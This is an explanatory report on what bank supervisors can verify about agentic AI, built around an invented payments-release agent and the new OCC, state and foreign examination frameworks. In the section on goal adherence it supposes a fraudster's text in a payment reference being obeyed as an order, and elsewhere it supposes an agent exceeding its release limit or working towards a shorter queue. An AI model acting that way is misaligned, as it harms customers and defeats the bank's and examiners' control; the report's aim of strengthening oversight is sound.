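# What a supervisory examiner can verify about an agentic AI system

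## Bank examinations and AI agents: the background

A prudential supervisor is a public authority that checks whether banks or insurers are sound enough to repay depositors and pay claims. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervise most other banks, and state commissioners supervise insurers. The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. All of them send officials, whom American agencies call examiners, into firms to read documents, question staff and check samples of the firms' work.

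AI agents now do some of the work that bank examiners check. An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses steps towards an assigned goal and carries them out through software tools. It can look up a customer, compare a name with a sanctions list and release a payment without an employee's involvement. American examiners have begun to ask about AI systems in routine examinations, according to unnamed sources in *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a June 2026 Reuters story in The Daily Record. The sources said a central concern is whether a system can do or access more than the bank intended. A bank can easily say that its agent stays within those limits, but this is harder to verify. How much an examiner can verify depends on how examinations are conducted and how agents work.

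### How an examination runs

Examiners judge whether a bank's policies, staff and controls can find and contain its risks. They test enough transactions to check that judgement, but they do not redo the bank's work. The OCC's *Bank Supervision Process* (2018), its central handbook for examiners, lists the aims of supervision as safe and sound operation, fair access to financial services, fair treatment of customers and compliance with the law.

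Under the handbook, every bank receives a full examination, partly on its premises, every 12 months, or every 18 months if it is well capitalised, well rated and has less than $3 billion in assets. A small bank's examination is usually one visit, while a larger bank's consists of several narrower examinations over the cycle. The examiner in charge first discusses the scope with management and sends a letter requesting documents. The team reads the documents, divides the work and holds an opening meeting at the bank. It then interviews staff, reviews policies and audit reports, and tests samples. If examiners still have doubts about the bank's audit or controls, they can use more detailed procedures. They present preliminary findings to management at an exit meeting, then issue a letter or a report of examination. By law, OCC examiners have prompt and unrestricted access to a bank's employees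 and to its records of any type, and the agency can also examine work that an outside company does for the bank.

European practice is similar. The ECB's *Guide to on-site inspections and internal model investigations* (2018) divides the process into eight steps, from the notification and first request for information, through a kick-off meeting and fieldwork, to a final report and the bank's action plan. The first request typically asks for an organisation chart, a description of procedures and, where useful, data on whole portfolios. The ECB (2026) reports that the average time from kick-off to final report fell from 33 weeks to 29 in 2026. The inspection team typically spends 4 to 16 of those weeks on site. The ECB expects to revise the guide by the end of 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

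Bank examinations have weaknesses even when they cover only ordinary banking. *A comparative review of worldwide on-site banking supervision trends* (Santoni, Rapalino and Nesti, 2025) discusses an International Monetary Fund study of 60 assessments of bank supervision carried out between 2012 and June 2023. In that study, on-site inspections were the second-largest weakness among supervisory techniques in advanced economies, partly because staff were scarce and visits infrequent. Both problems get worse when examiners have to check software that a bank can change overnight.

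Expertise is also scarce, so supervisors ration it. At community banks, which generally have up to $10 billion in assets, generalist examiners usually carry out the information technology review as well as the rest of the examination, according to the OCC. Specialists generally take the more complex technology examinations at midsize and large banks. The ECB can add outside consultants to an inspection team. AI agents do not fit this division of labour neatly. A generalist who knows payments can recognise a wrongly released payment at once but may not know whether the software could release another. An examiner with a background in information technology may know networks and databases well but have no training in machine learning, and for agents, that training is what distinguishes a specialist from a generalist.

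A joint rule of the OCC and the FDIC that took effect on November 2, 2026 changed what examiners can do with a finding (Orrick, *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention*, 2026). The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) summarises the two grounds on which examiners may now issue a matter requiring attention, a formal finding that the bank has to correct. The first is an imprudent practice that has materially harmed the bank's financial condition, or could reasonably be expected to harm it or to cause the deposit insurance fund a material loss. The second is an actual violation of a banking or banking-related law. The OCC (2026) told its staff that examiners can still mention a lesser weakness as a "supervisory observation", but may not demand an action plan or track whether the bank acted on it.

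Opponents of the rule argued that weak policies and procedures can be early signs of financial trouble. The OCC and FDIC answered in *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) that these commenters had not demonstrated the link and that the agencies' supervisory experience contradicted it. That experience must largely predate AI agents, so it only weakly supports the same conclusion about them. Still, under the rule, an examiner who finds only that a bank's paperwork on an agent is poor will often be able to offer only an observation. Evidence of what the agent did, or can do, gives the examiner stronger grounds for going beyond an observation.

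### An invented agent and its parts

This example uses an invented AI agent and invented numbers. A mid-sized bank's filters hold some outgoing payments because something looks wrong, such as a new payee, an odd amount or a name close to one on a sanctions list. The agent decides whether to release or refuse each held payment, and may release up to $10,000 per payment. It must escalate a case, which means handing it to a person instead of acting on it, if the case has a sanctions flag or signs that the customer is vulnerable. A sanctions flag marks a possible match with a person or firm with whom the law forbids dealings. A vulnerable customer may be, for example, confused, recently bereaved or under pressure from a fraudster. The agent decides 100,000 cases a quarter and escalates another 2,000.

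The system is built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. An outside vendor built the model and runs it on its own computers. For each case, the bank's software sends the model the details of the held payment and instructions, written by the bank, that describe the job and its limits. The model may reply with a request to use a tool, a program that does one specific thing, such as fetching the customer's payment history. The software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next request. Memory is whatever the system keeps from earlier steps or cases and feeds back to the model.

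Suppose the held payment is $4,200 to a new payee. The agent fetches the account history, finds two earlier payments to a company at the same address, sees that the sanctions result is clear, and asks the release tool to send the money. Before the tool runs, the permission layer, which is ordinary software, checks the request against fixed rules and access rights. It allows the $4,200 release. It should block a request to release $12,000, whatever text the model has produced. If the agent had found a note that the customer's son had called, worried about a stranger on the phone, it should have sent the case to the bank's human reviewers. An action log stores the inputs, tool calls, outputs and hand-overs.

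A bank can put the same limit in an agent's instructions or in its permissions, but the effect is different. The model will usually follow an instruction such as "Do not release more than $10,000," but it may not always do so. The same limit in the permission layer holds even when the model makes a mistake. A bank that describes its agent as "limited to $10,000" may mean either kind of limit.

### Why an agent is harder to examine than a credit score

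Banks have used statistical models for decades, and supervisors know how to examine them. A credit-scoring model takes a fixed set of facts about an applicant, such as income and missed payments, and returns a number. An examiner can enter the same facts again and expect the same number, and the bank can keep the exact version of the model it tested. In April 2026 the American agencies issued new guidance on managing model risk, but they excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" (quoted in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*). The OCC (2026) announced with the guidance that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of both.

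The most important difference is that an agent acts. A bad credit score does harm only when a person or another system relies on it, so somebody can catch the error first. When the payments agent errs, the money may already be gone. The risk depends less on how sophisticated an agent is than on what it can do. The OCC's framework for examiners, issued in November 2026, gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text.

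An agent can also make different tool calls each time it runs the same case, because language models commonly pick each piece of text partly at random from among likely continuations. Longer cases give it more chances to diverge. If the agent had a 98 percent chance of repeating each step of an earlier run, and the steps were independent, it would repeat all of a ten-step case only about 82 percent of the time (0.98^10). Many of the other paths would still end in the right decision. But an examiner who reruns one case and sees the right answer learns that the agent can get that case right, and little about how often it does.

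The vendor can replace the model without changing the product's name, or withdraw the version that the bank tested. The agent's decisions may then change even if the bank's instructions do not, and the bank's earlier test results would come from a system that no longer exists. A contract can require the vendor to give notice of changes or to keep the version fixed for a time. An examiner can read the contract and look for the version number in the log. Examiners would still be short of time, because the hypothetical agent would decide more than 220,000 cases during an examination of 29 weeks, the ECB's average.

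Human clerks are also inconsistent, and examiners have always handled this by sampling their work. An agent is in some ways easier to examine, because the bank can log every tool call and run the same case a thousand times. But a single fault in the agent can affect all 100,000 decisions in a quarter, while fifty clerks are unlikely to share exactly the same misunderstanding of the rules.

### Three claims and what would make them false

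An examiner cannot check a claim like "the agent operates under appropriate human oversight", because no particular event would show it to be false. The bank has to restate the claim so that evidence could contradict it. Claims about the payments agent's three most important properties might read as follows.

| Property | What the bank might claim | What would make the claim false |
|---|---|---|
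| Tool permissions: what the surrounding systems let the agent read, change or trigger | The agent cannot release a payment above $10,000. | Any working route to a larger release, even one that the agent has never used |
| Escalation: the handing of cases to a person | The agent escalates every case with a sanctions flag or signs of vulnerability. | One such case that the agent decided itself |
| Goal adherence: pursuit of the assigned goal within its limits, including in situations nobody tested | The agent works only to settle held payments correctly, in new situations as well as familiar ones. | Any situation in which it breaks a limit or works towards something else, such as a shorter queue |

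The permissions claim is about what the agent is able to do, and past behaviour is weak evidence for it. A log with no release above $10,000 is equally consistent with a solid barrier and with no barrier but an agent that has so far followed its instructions. A single deliberate attempt to release $10,001 can expose a missing barrier on the route it uses, but other routes would need their own tests.

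An examiner can check the escalation of sanctions flags more easily than the escalation of customers who show signs of vulnerability. A sanctions flag is a database entry, so anyone with the data can list the flagged cases and see which ones reached a person. Signs of vulnerability appear in free text and take judgement to recognise, so a missed case goes unnoticed until somebody reads it. The bank's figure of 2,000 escalations a quarter counts only the cases that were escalated, so it doesn't show how many the agent missed. If one in 200 of the 100,000 cases that the agent decided should have gone to a person, it missed 500 customers.

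Goal adherence is the most open-ended of the claims. If a fraudster writes in a payment's reference field that the bank's security team has already approved the transfer, and the agent treats the sentence as an order, then the claim that the agent keeps to its goal has been false since the day the bank switched it on. The log could not have shown this until the first such message arrived. Tests can find such situations one at a time, but no list of them is complete. A bank can therefore show at most that a serious search found nothing, and the examiner has to judge how serious the search was.

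### Statements, documents, records and tests

An examiner can have four kinds of evidence for any of these claims: statements from staff, documents the firm has written (such as policies or design papers), records that systems logged during the work, and the results of tests.

Ordinary lending shows how far they can diverge. In a hypothetical case in the OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), examiners take a sample of new instalment loans and find some that broke the bank's lending policy without the approval of the proper officer. The bank had a policy, and both its internal auditors and its independent loan reviewers had looked at the area and raised no concern about such loans. An examiner who stopped at those documents would have gone home satisfied. The loan files, which are records, showed otherwise. Talks with management then helped to explain why: the bank's checks before paying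 out a loan were not good enough to catch unapproved exceptions. To add a test, the examiner could ask the bank to submit a trial application that breaks the policy and watch whether the checks stop it. (Examiners often call the reading of a sample "testing" too, but a file on a past loan is a record, however carefully somebody reads it.)

A control can fail in its design or in its operation. Design concerns whether the control would work if people or systems followed it, and operation concerns whether it did work over a period. The checks in the OCC's example were poorly designed, and more diligence from the staff who ran them would not have fixed that. If the checks had been adequate but staff had skipped them in busy weeks, the fault would have been in operation. Documents can be good evidence of design, but to assess operation an examiner needs records that span the period, because a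 test shows only how the control behaved on the day. The OCC made a similar distinction in its 2018 handbook for faults that a bank had promised to fix. Examiners first verified that the bank had put the fix in place, and later validated that it was effective and would last. Until enough time had passed to tell, the matter stayed open as "pending validation".

For an agent, how long such evidence remains valid depends on which part of the system performs the task. Suppose the vendor replaces the model halfway through a quarter. If the permission layer enforces the $10,000 limit, evidence about the limit remains valid, because that software applies the same rule to requests from any model. The same is true of sanctions flags if the bank's own software routes flagged cases to reviewers before the model sees them. But the model itself has to recognise a frightened customer from a few lines of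 text, so for that task the examiner has half a quarter of evidence about one model and half a quarter about another.

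## What examiners are now told to ask

The OCC says its examiners received their first guide to banks' use of AI on November 4, 2026. For more than six months before that, the main federal guidance on models expressly excluded AI agents.

### The gap in the model risk guidance

Model risk is the danger that a bank will lose money or break the law because a model is wrong or somebody misuses it. American banks managed this risk under guidance called SR 11-7 from 2011 until April 17, 2026, when the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced it with new principles, SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced them, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes software that only follows fixed rules, and the guidance separately excludes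 generative and agentic AI.

The two exclusions cover most of the invented payments agent. Its language model is generative AI, and its permission layer is software that follows fixed rules. The filter that holds payments might count as a model if it uses statistics to score how closely a name resembles one on a sanctions list. An examiner working from the April guidance alone would therefore have had principles for examining the filter, but not the agent that releases the payments it holds.

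The guidance discusses model development, testing, validation, monitoring, governance and vendors' products. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank simply for ignoring the guidance, even for the models it covers.

An opinion article in American Banker approved of dropping a framework that did not fit large language models, because applying it rigidly had slowed careful deployment. But it argued that putting nothing in its place was dangerous. Examiners would still ask, on general grounds of safety and soundness, how a bank monitors and tests its generative and agentic AI. They would also ask about "effective challenge", which means criticism from informed people who are independent of the system's developers and can get the system changed. The article also cautioned that the Government Accountability Office,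 which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, even though the agencies had issued it as guidance.

The agencies had promised their request for information "in the near future", but the opening summary of the OCC's November framework, which explains how the April guidance relates to AI, does not cite one. The OCC had other reasons to act, having warned in its May *Semiannual Risk Perspective* that AI was "significantly transforming" the cyber threats to banks. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) took that report as a sign that governance guidance would follow.

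### Six pillars and sixteen components

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54, 2026) introduced the framework. Following an executive order of September 2026, the agency uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the framework also covers systems that are not superintelligent. The OCC prepared the text with the help of AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

The framework groups sixteen components, or areas of control, under six pillars. Human oversight and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars. The last column gives example questions that apply each pillar to the payments agent. These questions are not the OCC's wording.

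| Pillar | Components | A question about the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Which payments may the agent release or refuse? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | If it releases the wrong payment, can the bank get the money back? |
| Control | Human oversight; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | What would stop a release above $10,000? |
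| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human oversight; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Who watches the agent, and who answers for its errors? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Who would decide the held payments if the bank had to suspend the agent? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | What shows that the controls still work after the vendor replaces the model? |

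Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes each component. Under the first, a bank may write down what an agent should and should not do, who or what may start it, which data and systems it may use, what actions it could take, and when a person must review its work or suspend the agent. The bank may do this before deploying the agent and again after any material change. For the payments agent, this would be a page or two that an examiner could compare with the agent's actual access rights.

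The framework separates two kinds of human oversight. With a human "in the loop", a person approves an output or action before it takes effect. With a human "on the loop", a person monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The payments agent has a human in the loop only for the 2,000 cases a quarter that it escalates, about 2 percent of the total, so a bank that says it keeps a human in the loop may be describing only those cases. For the other 100,000, the agent has a human on the loop at best. If it worked only during office hours, it would decide more than three cases a minute, and one employee watching a screen could hardly read them, let alone stop a bad one.

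Several other components of the framework relate to how agents differ from older models. The April guidance excludes agents, but according to the framework, some of the guidance's principles may still be instructive. A bank may adapt the scope and frequency of its checks to how fast a system changes, how much its answers vary between runs, and how much it relies on models that a vendor keeps updating. Monitoring may cover average performance and also rare events that could cause serious harm. An average could hide the payments agent's failure to escalate 500 vulnerable customers in a quarter, because 99.5 percent of its decisions would be unaffected. The cybersecurity component treats the breadth of an agent's permissions as part of the attack surface, the set of openings an intruder could use, so each extra tool counts as a risk even if the agent has never used it.

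Testing and auditability get little space. Testing takes up roughly one of the about ten pages on the sixteen components. According to Morrison Foerster, the appropriate range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is. That is reasonable for a document that has to cover both a drafting assistant and an agent that moves money, but an examiner still has to judge whether 50 test cases are enough, or 5,000.

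### How a bank classes an agent's risk

The framework's main principle is that controls may need to be stronger when the possible consequences of failure or misuse are greater. The OCC says that a bank may classify a system by those consequences, by the "transfer of agency" (how much the bank lets the system decide and do) and by the degree of human oversight, and need not consider technical sophistication. A bank may weigh factors such as whether it can reverse a decision, how much the decision affects customers, how sensitive the data are, how broad the system's permissions are, and which other systems depend on it. The framework also includes an example method for sorting systems into risk tiers.

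On these criteria, the payments agent belongs in a high class, however simple its model is. It acts alone in 98 percent of cases, and the bank may not be able to recover the money it releases. Its permissions allow up to $10,000 a case, so it could release as much as $1 billion a quarter.

A generalist can apply most of these criteria. Judging how sophisticated a language model is takes training, but anybody who understands payments can tell whether the bank could recover one. Human oversight is harder to use as a criterion. If a bank puts its agent in a lower class because people supervise it, the class is only as reliable as the supervision, and the lower class may lead the bank and its examiner to check that supervision less thoroughly. An examiner can avoid this circularity by first classing the agent as if nobody supervised it.

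### A guide without obligations

The framework guides examiners and sets no expectations for banks, which is why many of its sentences use "may" or "could" where a rule would use "must". Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves. Examiners should ask how AI adds to familiar risks, such as credit, compliance and operational risk, rather than treat it as a separate category. They should also fit their work to the bank's size and complexity.

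By law, OCC examiners can see any record a bank has, but without a "must", the framework does not oblige a bank to create one. Suppose the payments bank stores each payment and its outcome but deletes the agent's tool calls after a week. The examiner could still read the payment records, which other rules require banks to keep. Those would show that the agent released $4,200 to a new payee, but not whether it had looked at the account history first. The examiner could not fault the bank under the framework for deleting the tool calls.

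Banks may do more than the text requires. Schroeder (2026), in the Reuters report *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, notes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance although it does not bind them. A bank that knows what its examiner will look for has good reason to have it ready. But this general pattern may not apply here, because the framework states more firmly than most guidance that it sets no expectations for banks. It should become clearer after a full cycle of examinations whether banks will treat the framework as a checklist. The OCC plans to update it regularly in the meantime.

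### State, insurance and foreign supervisors

State banking supervisors acted first, in September 2026, when their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), published an AI Supervisory Framework with the questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies supervise about 79 percent of American banks. That is a share of the number of banks, not of their assets, and the OCC supervises several of the largest. According to the CSBS release, carried by Targeted News Service, the framework also covers nonbank financial companies that hold state licences.

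The state framework covers the generative systems that the April guidance left out, as PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) points out. It also seems to require more of firms than the OCC's does. PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) describes state regulators as giving firms more concrete expectations for documenting how they use AI, manage its risks and protect consumers. A state examiner may therefore find a fuller file on an agent than an OCC examiner does, though the file is still the firm's own description of its agent.

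Insurance supervisors have gone further in testing their questions. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators coordinate, has developed an AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, and twelve states have piloted it. The insurer fills in all four parts of the 2025 draft, which cover how much it uses AI, how it governs that use, how its high-risk systems work and what data they take in. At a meeting of the association's working group on August 31, 2026, a participant named Crockett called the pilot process effective and credited the states' continued engagement and collaboration, according to draft minutes in NAIC (2026). That is an encouraging sign that a dozen regulators can use one set of questions, but it doesn't show that the insurers' answers were true. The states could learn that only by comparing some of the answers with what the insurers'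 systems did.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises both banks and insurers, addressed its October 2026 guidelines to firms, not examiners. In its November 2025 consultation draft, which covered generative AI and agents, MAS asked firms to keep an accurate inventory of their AI and to rate each use by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. The OCC, by contrast, lets banks set technical sophistication aside. MAS also proposed controls over a system's whole life, from data and testing to human oversight and changes. MAS guidelines are not legally binding, but MAS can consider how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk. A MAS examiner can therefore hold a missing inventory against a bank more directly than an OCC examiner can.

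Elsewhere, supervisors have mostly worked from rules about models. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk have applied to larger banks since May 2024. In 2025, the ECB added material on machine learning to its guide to the internal models banks use to calculate their capital. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published a guideline on model risk in September 2025 that explicitly covers AI and takes effect in May 2027. These rules give an examiner a firm basis for asking how a bank validated a model, but they help less with an agent's permissions, because those are part of the software around the model.

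### What kind of evidence the questions bring in

How useful a question is to an examiner depends on what the bank can provide in reply, so the next table sorts twelve questions by the minimum evidence needed to answer each one. The first three cover subjects that American regulators have been asking banks about, according to Schroeder. The other nine turn considerations from the OCC framework, as Morrison Foerster summarises them, into questions.

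| Question | Least evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| How does the bank use advanced AI models? | Statement |
| What limits does it place on them? | Statement |
| How does it monitor them? | Statement |
| What should the agent do, and what should it not do? | Document |
| Which data and systems may it use, and what actions could it take? | Document |
| When must a person review its work or suspend it? | Document |
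| Who owns the agent, where did it come from, and how much does it decide alone? | Document |
| How did the bank class its risk, before deployment and after material changes? | Document |
| How has it performed against the bank's thresholds, including on rare but harmful events? | Record |
| Which incidents and control exceptions have occurred? | Record |
| Can the bank suspend the agent and recover from its failures? | Test |
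| How does the agent perform in the bank's tests? | Test |

A bank can answer eight of the twelve questions without showing anything the agent has done. The true number may be higher, because an examiner who does not watch a test receives a report of it, which is a document. The totals also depend on which twelve questions are chosen. More questions on the governance components would add documents, and more on monitoring would add records. An examiner can also ask for better evidence than the minimum. On permissions, for example, the examiner could ask for the access settings exported directly from the system, or ask the bank to attempt a release of $10,001.

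The questions about tool permissions therefore cover the right subject but are too easy for a bank to satisfy. Reuters' sources were worried about systems that can do more than a bank intended, and a document can describe only what the bank intended. If the payments bank's $10,000 limit existed only in the instructions to the model, the bank could still give truthful, well-organized answers to all of the first eight questions. Its performance figures and list of incidents might also show no problems.

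The framework covers escalation somewhat better, since it includes questions about both the rule and its results. A document can state that the agent must escalate every customer who shows signs of vulnerability, and records can show how many it escalated. But the question about incidents covers only the failures to escalate that somebody noticed.

The questions are least useful for checking goal adherence. A bank can describe the agent's goal perfectly even if the agent would abandon it after reading a fraudster's instructions in a payment reference. Only the last question, about the bank's own tests, directly addresses goal adherence, and its usefulness depends on whether the bank tested for such instructions.

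Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is more optimistic. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), he argues that examiners already have tools for making sure that these systems operate safely, even though federal guidance has stopped short of rules. His case is strong for records, because examiners have always drawn samples of loans and compared them with policy, and they can do the same with an agent's decisions. The framework doesn't prevent this, but it leaves the step to the judgement of each examiner, who may have only a few weeks to cover a whole bank.

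### A higher bar for formal criticism

An examiner who finds a weakness now needs stronger grounds to make a bank correct it. Forvis Mazars' *FinReg Focus* (2026) traces the change to a package of August 27, 2026, which had two legally distinct parts. A joint rule of the OCC and the FDIC ties a matter requiring attention to material financial harm or a broken law. Separately, the OCC applied and refined the new standards for the banks it supervises. The joint rule took effect two days before the OCC issued its AI framework, which contains the new questions for examiners.

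The agencies said the standards would direct examiners to material financial risks instead of process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. This fits with the framework's call to adapt an examination to the consequences of each use. It is especially appealing for AI because a bank can write a polished policy on agents in an afternoon without making any agent safer. If examiners can achieve less by criticising paperwork, they may spend more of their time on what agents do. In return, banks take on more of the responsibility for managing downside risk themselves, as Sanneh (2026) describes in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*.

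Opponents fear that examiners will have to wait too long. In October 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called on the regulators to scrap the policies, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to stay ahead of growing AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Her objection is strongest for weaknesses that can do great damage before they show up in a bank's accounts. It is weaker for small faults that a bank would have corrected anyway, where the agencies have a fair point about wasted effort.

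Suppose the payments agent failed to escalate 500 vulnerable customers in a quarter, each lost $3,000 to fraud, and the bank has $2 billion in capital. Repaying every customer would cost $1.5 million, less than 0.1% of that capital. The losses could ruin some customers but would probably not count as material harm to the bank. Unless the agent's errors also broke a relevant law, the examiner might now be able to offer only an observation.

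If nothing stops the release tool from accepting a request for $200 million, however, one mistake could cost the bank a tenth of its capital. The rule covers harm that an examiner can reasonably expect as well as harm that has happened, so the examiner could argue for a formal finding before any money was lost. The bank could reply that the agent has never requested more than $10,000 and that nobody should expect it to. The outcome would then depend on how likely a very large request is, and the agent's record so far provides little evidence about that.

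The agencies want examiners to concentrate on harm, but an examiner often needs the action log to find it. If the payments bank deletes its agent's tool calls after a week, that is a documentation problem, which on its own would usually justify no more than an observation. The bank does not have to act on an observation, so at the next examination the examiner may again have only a week of tool calls to read.

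## Checking that the inventory is complete

Examiners can ask these questions only about agents they know exist. They usually learn of agents from the bank's inventory, its list of AI systems, and use it to choose which ones to examine closely. An agent that the bank left off the list may escape examination entirely. The OCC's (2026) November framework has no separate component for inventories, but *SR 26-2 lands*, an article by the software vendor Roval AI, predicts that examiners of agents will start by asking for the inventory.

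### What an entry has to contain

An entry is useful if an examiner can check each part of it against something outside the inventory. The table shows an entry for the payments agent, with invented details.

| Field | Entry | What an examiner can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of payment operations | That person's own account of the job |
| Purpose | Release or refuse held outgoing payments | A few of the agent's recent cases |
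| Vendor | The company that runs the model | The contract and the latest invoice |
| Model version | The exact version, not just the product name | The version number in the action log |
| Tools | Account history, sanctions result, release, refuse, escalate | The tool calls in the action log |
| Permissions | Release up to $10,000 per payment | Settings exported from the permission layer |
| Escalation rules | Sanctions flags and signs of vulnerability | The bank's policy and the reviewers' queue |
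| Date of last change | October 12, 2026 | Software change records |

Inventories designed for older models lack some of these fields. RiskTemplate (2026), which sells compliance templates, recommends recording the model's name, use, risk tier, business owner, validation status and deployment date. Those fields would identify a credit-scoring model and the person responsible for it. For the payments agent, they would omit the tools and the $10,000 limit, and the deployment date would not show that the vendor replaced the model last week. Roval AI's version suits agents better because it includes the underlying model, the tools and the data the agent can reach. CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents*, also from a vendor, adds how often somebody reviews the agent. None of the three includes escalation rules.

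The date of the last change shows whether the bank's test results are still current. Insurance regulators already look at AI systems' change histories, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*.

### Accuracy and completeness

To test whether an inventory is complete, an examiner picks a system that the bank is running and looks for its entry. Picking an entry and comparing it with the system it describes tests only the inventory's accuracy and cannot find unlisted agents. A bank that runs 400 agents but lists only 40 could pass the accuracy test on every entry.

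Financial auditors work in both directions for the same reason. To check that the debts in a company's ledger are real, they start with the ledger and look for the invoices. To find debts that the company left out, they start with invoices and later payments and look for the ledger entries.

Accuracy tests are still worth doing because they can show that the bank switched an agent off months ago, or that an entry names a model version the vendor has withdrawn. They can also uncover past gaps in the inventory. RiskTemplate advises banks to add a system before it goes live. If the payments agent's entry dates from June but its first tool call was in March, the bank ran it unlisted for three months.

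Surveys suggest that many firms' inventories have gaps. Larridin's *New study shows C-suite leaders highly confident in AI ROI* reports that 38% of companies had a complete inventory of their AI applications, based on a 2026 survey of more than 350 senior leaders at companies with at least 1,000 employees. Larridin sells software for measuring AI use, so it benefits from a low figure. But the true share could be even lower, because a leader who has never heard of an application will not notice that it is missing from the inventory.

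Other surveys support this caution about firms' own assessments, although they cover AI controls in general. *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports on a survey of 525 American professionals who work with or oversee AI. The audit firm Schellman, which sponsored the survey, concluded that only 27% of organisations were ready for an audit, although 74% said they were. Bankers seem less confident. In Grant Thornton's 2026 survey, *Banking insights*, only 18% of banking executives were sure they could pass an independent audit of their AI controls. Both firms sell services to companies that doubt their controls, and neither figure comes from counting a firm's agents. These surveys suggest that a gap is likely, but an examiner has to search the particular bank to measure it.

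### Searching for unlisted agents

The examiner and the bank first have to agree on what counts as an agent. Oriserve's *573 Enterprise Leaders, Five Tech Layers, One Verdict*, a vendor's summary of a VentureBeat survey, reports that 71% of technical leaders said at most a quarter of their "agents" could complete multi-step work unsupervised. Most of the agents that couldn't were simple chatbots. A bank's list of agents can therefore be long but contain few real ones, and it can omit a "workflow assistant" that issues refunds. It is safer to ask for every system in which an AI model can trigger an action, whatever the bank calls it.

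A size threshold can also leave systems off the inventory. Under NAIC's *Summary of Changes* (2026), which describes revisions to the insurance regulators' questionnaire, an insurer may report only the AI use above a materiality threshold that it chooses and discloses. If a bank set a similar threshold at $50,000 per decision, it would leave out the payments agent, which can release only $10,000 at a time but up to $1 billion a quarter. An examiner can ask what the threshold is and how many systems fall below it.

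The search itself has five steps:

1. Get the inventory as it stood on a fixed date, and ask how the bank compiled it.
2. Request other lists covering the same date from the departments that keep them for their own purposes, such as accounts payable.
3. Look in the inventory for each system that appears on those lists and might be an agent.
4. Ask the responsible employee about each one that has no entry, and check the answer against records.
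5. Find out what each unlisted agent can do and how the bank missed it.

Five lists are particularly useful, including the list of service accounts and the API logs. A service account is an account that a program, rather than a person, uses to sign in to the bank's systems. An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another, so API logs can show which of the bank's programs use an AI model.

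| List | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service accounts | Agents with their own access to payments or customer data | Agents that share an account or use an employee's | A generalist with a background in information technology |
| Payments to AI vendors | Agents and models that the bank buys directly | Free tools, and AI inside products bought for another purpose | Any generalist |
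| Network or API logs | Programs that send requests to an outside model | Agents that run on a vendor's computers or an employee's own device | A generalist with a background in information technology |
| Software change records | New functions in existing systems | Changes that a vendor makes without telling the bank | Any generalist, with help on technical terms |
| Staff tool approvals | Tools that employees asked to use | Tools that employees use without asking | Any generalist |

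An examiner can use these lists without training in machine learning or access to the model's internals. The examiner can ask for a summary of the logs, with one line for each program and the outside service it contacts, instead of millions of separate requests. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026) notes that a firm that says it uses no AI could still have to produce its software and vendor inventories, its list of approved tools and its records of recent platform changes.

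Suppose one service account at the invented bank can issue refunds, and no inventory entry matches it. The technology department says the account belongs to a simple script. The examiner asks for a week of the account's activity and the network log for the same week. If the script sends each customer's complaint to an outside AI model and then issues a refund based on the reply, it is an agent.

Shared accounts make it harder to check that the inventory is complete. According to Oriserve, 69% of enterprises in the VentureBeat survey allowed several users or programs to sign in with the same credentials. Five agents sharing one account would appear as a single line, so the examiner also has to ask which programs use each account.

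The bank should already have done much of this work. In March 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore published a handbook, written with financial institutions, that covers identifying AI use as well as the inventory itself (Rahmat Lim, *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector*, 2026). RiskTemplate's *AI Model Inventory Template* (2026) describes a search in which a bank asks department heads about any tool that makes automated recommendations, predictions or decisions, because many department heads do not think of their tools as AI. The bank then searches vendor contracts for phrases such as "machine learning" and "automated scoring", and asks those vendors whether AI affects what the bank receives.

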